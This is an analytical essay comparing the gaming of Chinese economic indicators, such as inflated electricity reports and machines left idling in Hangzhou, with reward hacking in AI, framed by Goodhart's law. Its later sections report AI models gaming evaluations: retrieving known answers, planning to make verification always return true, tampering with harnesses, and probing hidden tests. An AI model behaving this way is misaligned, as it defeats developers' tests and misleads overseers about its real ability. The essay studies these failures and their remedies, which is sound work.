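In June 2012 Keith Bradsher reported in The New York Times that local officials were hiding a fall in electricity use. The economy was slowing sharply as the Party prepared to replace its top leaders, which had not happened together since 1989. Officials at every level were waiting to hear about promotions and transfers. According to the version in the Taipei Times, power executives said that local and provincial governments had forced plant managers not to report the full slowdown to Beijing. The Fiscal Times' *China's Economy Down More Than We Thought* (2012) quoted a chief executive's account, from the same investigation, that officials told managers to report a decline as zero change.

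An executive with access to grid data said that electricity use in Shandong and Jiangsu, two industrial provinces, had fallen by more than 10% in the year to May, but an economist with ties to the National Bureau of Statistics said that cities and provinces across the country were reporting flat or slightly rising use. Unburned coal was also piling up. The port of Qinhuangdao held a record 9.5 million tonnes, more than at the low point of the 2008 financial crisis.

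The Bureau denied that economic data had been overstated, calling the allegation "not rooted in evidence." But the economist with ties to the Bureau said officials had begun asking about the electricity figures. Some investors were relying on those figures. Mark Mobius, of the fund manager Templeton, cited electricity production as a reason to think the economy was not doing so badly.

The allegation remains unproven. The National Energy Administration reported that national electricity use in May was 5.2% higher than a year earlier. That is compatible with large falls in two provinces only if use was growing strongly elsewhere. In *China Data Fraud Spreads* (Lelyveld 2012), Derek Scissors of the Heritage Foundation said the figures were "definitely being falsified." But Lelyveld noted that the only evidence came from other figures that might also be false, and that the coal could have come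 from unrecorded mines. In June, electricity production was exactly the same as a year earlier. The Hoover Institution gave the optimists' explanation, that heavy industry can slow much faster than the rest of the economy when investment falls and firms sell off their inventories.

Doubtful electricity figures could still be useful. The Dallas Fed (2012) argued in August that China's reported industrial output was too high for the amount of electricity industry was using. If officials had also inflated the electricity figures, the true gap would have been larger and this particular conclusion stronger.

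### Idle machines in 2020

By late February 2020, new coronavirus cases in China were falling and local governments wanted businesses to reopen. Many reported electricity consumption to Beijing as a proxy for the return to work, according to *Chinese Firms Are Leaving Lights and Equipment Running to Boost Recovery Figures* (Yuan and Li, 2020). The central planning agency had already praised the rich coastal province of Zhejiang for getting more than 90% of its businesses back to work.

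Caixin's full investigation, *Lights Are On but No One's Working* (2020), reports that Hangzhou, the provincial capital, wanted companies' electricity use to reach 75% of its 8 January level on Saturday 29 February, and 90% by 10 March. Because 8 January was a Wednesday before the outbreak had disrupted business, 75% was harder to reach on a Saturday. A civil servant in one district said that when Beijing began using power consumption to check the return to work, factories were told to leave their equipment idling all day. Offices had to keep computers and air conditioners on. The civil servant estimated that the real rate of resumption in one industrial park that weekend was 40%.

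The government was subsidising electricity, and many companies would rather waste a little money on power than annoy local officials, who in some places had their own quotas to meet. A company in Wenzhou, another city in Zhejiang, confirmed that it had a target of half its pre-outbreak power use and was running its air conditioners all day to reach it.

Caixin had several sources, but their accounts do not show how widespread the practice was. One company insider in the Hangzhou district had seen the instructions in several corporate chat groups. Another had received them, but that insider's company was already operating normally. An executive whose firm was running at a fifth of its capacity had not heard of the target.

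The 40% and the 75% also measure different things. Resumption can mean that a firm has reopened, that its staff are back or that it is producing at its usual rate, and its power use need not match any of these. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The resumption of work and production is in progress* (2020) reports that, on the same Saturday, 94.5% of Shanghai's larger industrial firms had resumed work, but only 64.6% of their staff were back and they were at 66% of capacity. An honest factory could therefore have been open with most of its machines off, or have produced nothing while using a lot of power to run cold stores. The stronger evidence of gaming in Hangzhou is the instruction to run idle equipment, which only makes sense as a way to raise the electricity reading.

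The head of a factory in Botou, a small city south of Beijing, told Caixin that the local government had reported the factory as reopened while still forbidding it to produce, had asked it for false staff numbers and had coached workers on what to tell inspectors. The government replied that some firms had registered as reopened before they were ready to start production.

The slump was still visible in total electricity use despite the idling. Zhejiang used 21.3% less electricity in January and February than a year earlier, and national use fell 7.8%, according to Caixin's *China’s Electricity Consumption Drops by Most in Five Years* (2020). The article warned that idle equipment might be concealing a deeper fall. In Hangzhou, this can hardly apply to February, because the instructions took effect on the last day of the month. In March, Zhejiang's electricity use was 6.9% below the previous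 year (China Daily, 2021), a large improvement, but nobody can say how much of it came from idling machines.

### Targets that pushed the other way

Officials have also had reasons to keep energy figures down. The five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 set a binding target of reducing energy use per unit of GDP by 20%. As the deadline approached, some provincial leaders imposed blackouts to meet the target, according to Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice*. The blackouts actually reduced electricity use, but they also stopped people from working. They later made growth in 2011 look better, because it was measured against months when the power had been off.

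Because the target was a ratio of energy use to GDP, officials could also meet it by exaggerating GDP. Overstating GDP by 10% lowers the reported ratio by about 9%. The target was meant to restrain wasteful growth, but it gave officials another reason to inflate GDP.

In March 2020, companies in Zhejiang were wasting electricity to please the government. By December, they could not get enough of it. As exports boomed late that year, the province restricted electricity to meet its year-end targets for energy and coal, according to a brokerage report cited in *China suffers worst power blackouts in a decade, on post-coronavirus export boom*.

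### Why the figures had been reliable

Somebody pays for metered electricity, as for rail cargo and bank loans. The allegations from 2012 suggest that payment keeps meter readings accurate but doesn't prevent false figures in the reports sent to Beijing. The executive who could see the grid data knew that electricity use had fallen, so the meters were apparently working. An auditor could have exposed the false figures by comparing the reports with the bills.

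In Hangzhou, companies were using electricity without producing anything. An audit would have found nothing wrong, because the meters recorded the electricity correctly and somebody paid for it. This is close to Goodhart's original statement about regularities. Power use had been a good guide to factory activity as long as firms ran machines only to make things, but the target gave them another reason to run them.

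Electricity was still metered and billed as it had been in January, so metering and billing were not enough to keep the figure reliable. The absence of a target had mattered too, but the 2012 case shows that a figure can come under pressure without a formal target. Nobody described a quota for electricity use that year, but officials wanted to look successful. Li's method worked best while few people knew that anyone was using it. By 2012 everyone knew that falling electricity use would cast doubt on growth figures, so an honest electricity figure increased officials' risk of exposure, the risk at the center of Wallace's argument.

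Officials can still raise electricity use only so far, because a 10% increase means supplying and paying for the extra power every day. This probably makes electricity use harder to inflate for long, though a subsidy makes it easier.

Bank lending has less protection of this kind, because a new loan brings in money at once and the repayments come later. Chang and colleagues found that local governments took on more debt when they fell short of their growth targets. To the extent that this debt came from banks, missing a target would have raised the loan figures, and in an index that gives loans 60% of the weight, the extra borrowing would have looked like economic strength.

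## What the case shows about objectives given to AI systems

Developers usually train an AI system to raise a score that stands in for something they cannot write down exactly. Writers on AI therefore often cite Goodhart's law, but they illustrate it with other cases. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) uses the bounty on rat tails in colonial Hanoi, where rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a nail factory that met its quota with tiny, useless nails. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) uses Soviet production targets, English hospitals and American schools. The link between the law and China comes from writing about China, such as The China Project's *The Quantified Country*. No AI paper appears to develop the GDP case in detail.

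Inflated provincial GDP in China is a better example of Goodhart's law than some of the popular ones. The story of the Soviet nail factory is apocryphal, whereas economists have checked Chinese growth figures against electricity use and satellite images.

### False readings and pointless work

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. The solutions were correct, but the score no longer measured the ability to solve the problems.

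A system can also corrupt the reward signal itself. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) lists disabled checks and falsified intermediate results among its examples. Rogero quotes reasoning, published in March 2025, in which an OpenAI model in training planned to make a verification function always return "true". Rewriting the reward function would be more extreme, and the evidence for it is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models did so in under 1% of trials, after training on a series of increasingly gameable tasks.

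False GDP reports resemble interference with the signal, because the economy stays the same and only the number sent to Beijing changes. Debt-funded building and Hangzhou's idling machines resemble specification gaming, because the roads exist and the meter readings are accurate, but neither still shows what the government wanted to know.

This difference affects which remedies can work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on training a coding model, describes testing the model's code in a separate environment so that changes the model made could not affect the program that graded it. China did something similar when it made larger firms send their figures directly to the National Bureau of Statistics. This separation protects the measurement, but it cannot detect a machine running for no purpose. In Hangzhou, an inspector on the factory floor could have done that. Beam's developers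 handled the equivalent problem by having another model examine the code that passed, and they gave no reward to anything it classified as a hack.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail. The Chinese case has a plausible example of each:

| Variant | How the measure fails | Chinese example |
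|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks lucky errors | Promoting a governor after a lucky year |
| Extremal | The measure moves into a range where its old link to the goal no longer holds | Keeping growth up with debt after 2010 |
| Causal | The person relying on the measure intervenes and breaks the link | A city government having machines run to raise its own indicator of recovery |
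| Adversarial | Somebody with different aims distorts the measure | Falsifying GDP |

The extremal example is debatable. Growth was lower after 2010 than before, so the measure itself was not extreme, although the borrowing needed to sustain that growth may have been.

Whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends on whose measure is distorted. Hangzhou's case was causal if the city government distorted an indicator it was using to learn how far business had recovered, and adversarial if it distorted Beijing's indicator to impress Beijing. Most Chinese officials are in both positions, since they set targets for the level below and answer to the level above.

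The closest fit is a form of adversarial failure that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story that the British in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. An incentive changes what the agent wants:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's measure

The agent then finds another factor that raises the measure, one that was constant or unnoticed when the regulator chose the measure. In Hangzhou, that factor was running machines without making anything.

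### Errors that exist before anyone is judged

Mathematical work on the law usually starts from a simpler model:

M = G + ξ

When people select the candidates that score highest on a measure, they hope that those candidates also do well on the goal, but the measure contains errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If both the goal and the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score remains a sign of doing better on the goal, though an increasingly weak one. If the errors have a thick tail, meaning that huge ones are rare but not negligible, the highest scores can be a sign of doing worse.

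Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality, which runs from 0 to 1, plus an error, and that only candidates scoring at least 5 pass. A perfect candidate needs an error of at least 4, and a worthless one needs an error of at least 5. With one kind of thick-tailed error, the errors above any given level are on average 25% larger than that level. The perfect candidates who pass then have an average error of 5 and an average score of 6, while the worthless ones who pass have a higher average score of 6.25, all of it error.

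Perfect candidates are still more likely to pass, but this advantage shrinks as the bar rises, until the people selected are no better than the candidates as a whole. The result reverses if true quality has a much thicker tail than the errors, because an exceptional score then usually reflects exceptional quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main theorems assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption and constructed an example in which selecting ever higher scores drives the goal towards its minimum. They say that neither their work nor the earlier paper includes an adversarial player.

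This omission matters for China because officials there produced errors in response to being judged by their superiors, whereas in the simple model the errors already exist and selection only sorts through them. The exaggeration in Zeng and Zhou's data shrank when mayors turned 58, which would not happen if the distribution of errors were fixed. For the same reason, a developer who tests a measure before training a system on it may learn little about the errors that training will produce.

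Deliberate errors are not always worse for selection than accidental ones. In Xiong's model, governors in the same position all overstate by the same amount, so their ranking stays correct even though every figure is false. The ranking goes wrong when some governors have more to gain than others from exaggerating.

### Are several measures safer than one?

The usual lesson from Li's dinner is that several hard-to-fake measures are safer than one that is easy to fake. Thomas and Uminsky recommend a "slate" of measures for AI, partly because gaming several at once is harder. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for awarding bonuses.

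Li's three figures only partly support this lesson. All three involve payments, which discourage false entries. But an official who borrows from a bank to build an unneeded railway increases bank loans, the electricity used by steelworks and the freight needed to carry the steel. GDP rises too, so all four measures agree but are misleading. Electricity and freight also both undercount services.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how much averaging helps. For J measures with equally large errors, the variance of the average error is

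σ² × (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) × ρ)

where σ² is the variance of each measure's error and ρ is the average correlation between the errors. With unrelated errors, three measures cut the variance to a third. With a correlation of 0.6, they cut it only to 73%, and no number of further measures can bring it below 60%.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the measures share. Detecting one requires outside evidence, such as the satellite images that economists used to check Chinese GDP. Any errors in that evidence must also be independent of those in the measures, which is why Clark and his co-authors had to correct for night lights running on electricity.

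AI developers often use reward models, which score another model's answers during training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking. But in an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent a late collapse, in which the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell while the reward kept rising. The model had apparently found answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

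*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that an error shared by several judges can harm the model they train even when nobody games it. Yue and Vance trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other models as judges. One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions that were not in its training, one of the trained models then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. A majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the models trained with it refused 85% and 95% of the capitals. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss.

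Using several measures is therefore safer to the extent that they go wrong for different reasons. Being hard to fake is a separate advantage, and Li's figures were stronger in that respect than in their independence from one another.

### What the remedies cost

Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018) discusses four defences against gaming: diversifying measures, keeping them secret, choosing them after the event, and randomising them. All have drawbacks. Diverse measures, for example, are harder to game, but they also make it harder for people to know what to aim for and for designers to foresee how people will cheat.

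People cannot game a measure they do not know about, which protected Li's private method in 2007. Manheim warns that a measure becomes less secret as people see who gets rewarded, and that managers may leak it if their own results depend on it. Such leaks would be a serious problem in China, where a city's leaders look better when its counties do. Secrecy can also fail in AI testing. Rogero reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol submitting code designed to expose a task's hidden tests.

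If evaluators choose the measures or their weights after the work is done, people have no definite target to game. But this delays feedback, can seem unfair and lets evaluators play favourites. In the Chinese Communist Party, where ties to senior leaders already help officials rise, such favouritism could be worse than relying on inflated GDP. Drawing the weights at random removes the favouritism, but then the rewards no longer reflect what matters most. This drawback is easier to accept when training a model, because nobody's career depends on the draw.

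Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching a minimum instead of for scoring as high as possible. The Chinese evidence is discouraging, since reported growth clustered just above the targets. A minimum removes the reason to exaggerate beyond it, but gives anyone slightly below it a strong reason to exaggerate enough to reach it.

Whichever defence developers choose, a check that they use as a training signal can lose its value as a check.

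### How far the comparison holds

Officials know the rules and fear punishment, whereas training shapes a model's behaviour directly. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training does not reliably produce a model that satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and the model are all limited. A model may therefore cheat because training reinforced the habit, without weighing gains against risks as Wallace's officials do. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) takes the comparison with people much further, treating the relation between designer and AI as an exact case of an economic problem in which workers with several tasks neglect the ones their employer cannot easily measure.

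This difference is smaller than it looks. Some recent models reason about how they are being evaluated, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*. Knowing the rules does not always stop them from cheating. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero cites, the cheating rate was 80% with or without the instruction "Please do not cheat."

Promotion can also work somewhat like training a model. If Zeng and Zhou are right that superiors rewarded reported growth regardless of the satellite data, the system would have promoted officials who exaggerated even if none of them did it to get promoted. Punishment works differently, because a fine deters an official who expects it, while withholding reward changes what a model learns whether or not the model predicts it. But both depend on someone detecting the cheating.

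Another objection is that the central government got real growth from its target. The China Project's *Is China losing GDP religion?* (2022) argues that Beijing's limited information about the localities gave officials a reason to promote growth, even as they profited personally. Pursuing a proxy can be better than doing nothing, but that depends on the starting point. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the true value is the sum of two goods, x and y, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20. Somebody who maximises x alone ends up with about 4.25 of x and none of y. This raises the total from 4 to 4.25 if they started with 2 of each, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if they started with 3 of each.

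On this reasoning, a crude growth target does more good in a poor country than in one that already has much to lose. That fits Chang and colleagues' finding that China's targets became harmful only after 2010. How much the target contributed to earlier growth is uncertain, since Pang and colleagues found that stiffer competition for promotion did not change what cities spent. Neth suggests pursuing a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. To do this, the central government would have needed a way other than GDP to notice the decline.

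Calling historical events "reward hacking" can make the term too vague to be useful. When a 2026 blog post applied it to the grand Soviet and Nazi pavilions at the 1937 World's Fair in Paris, commenters objected. One asked what the reward was and who the agents were, and doubted that anyone had gained much reward. Chinese provincial GDP is a much clearer case because there was a published score, officials who tried to raise it, and superiors who judged them by it.

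But the term "reward hacking" is ambiguous even within AI. Azarbal (2026), in *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, distinguishes behaviour that a faulty reward reinforces during training from cheating on a task described to the model. Officials who game a target they know about are closer to the model that cheats. For such models, Azarbal suggests making them more willing to admit failure, as well as using tests that are harder to cheat. The equivalent in China would be letting officials report weak growth without losing a promotion.
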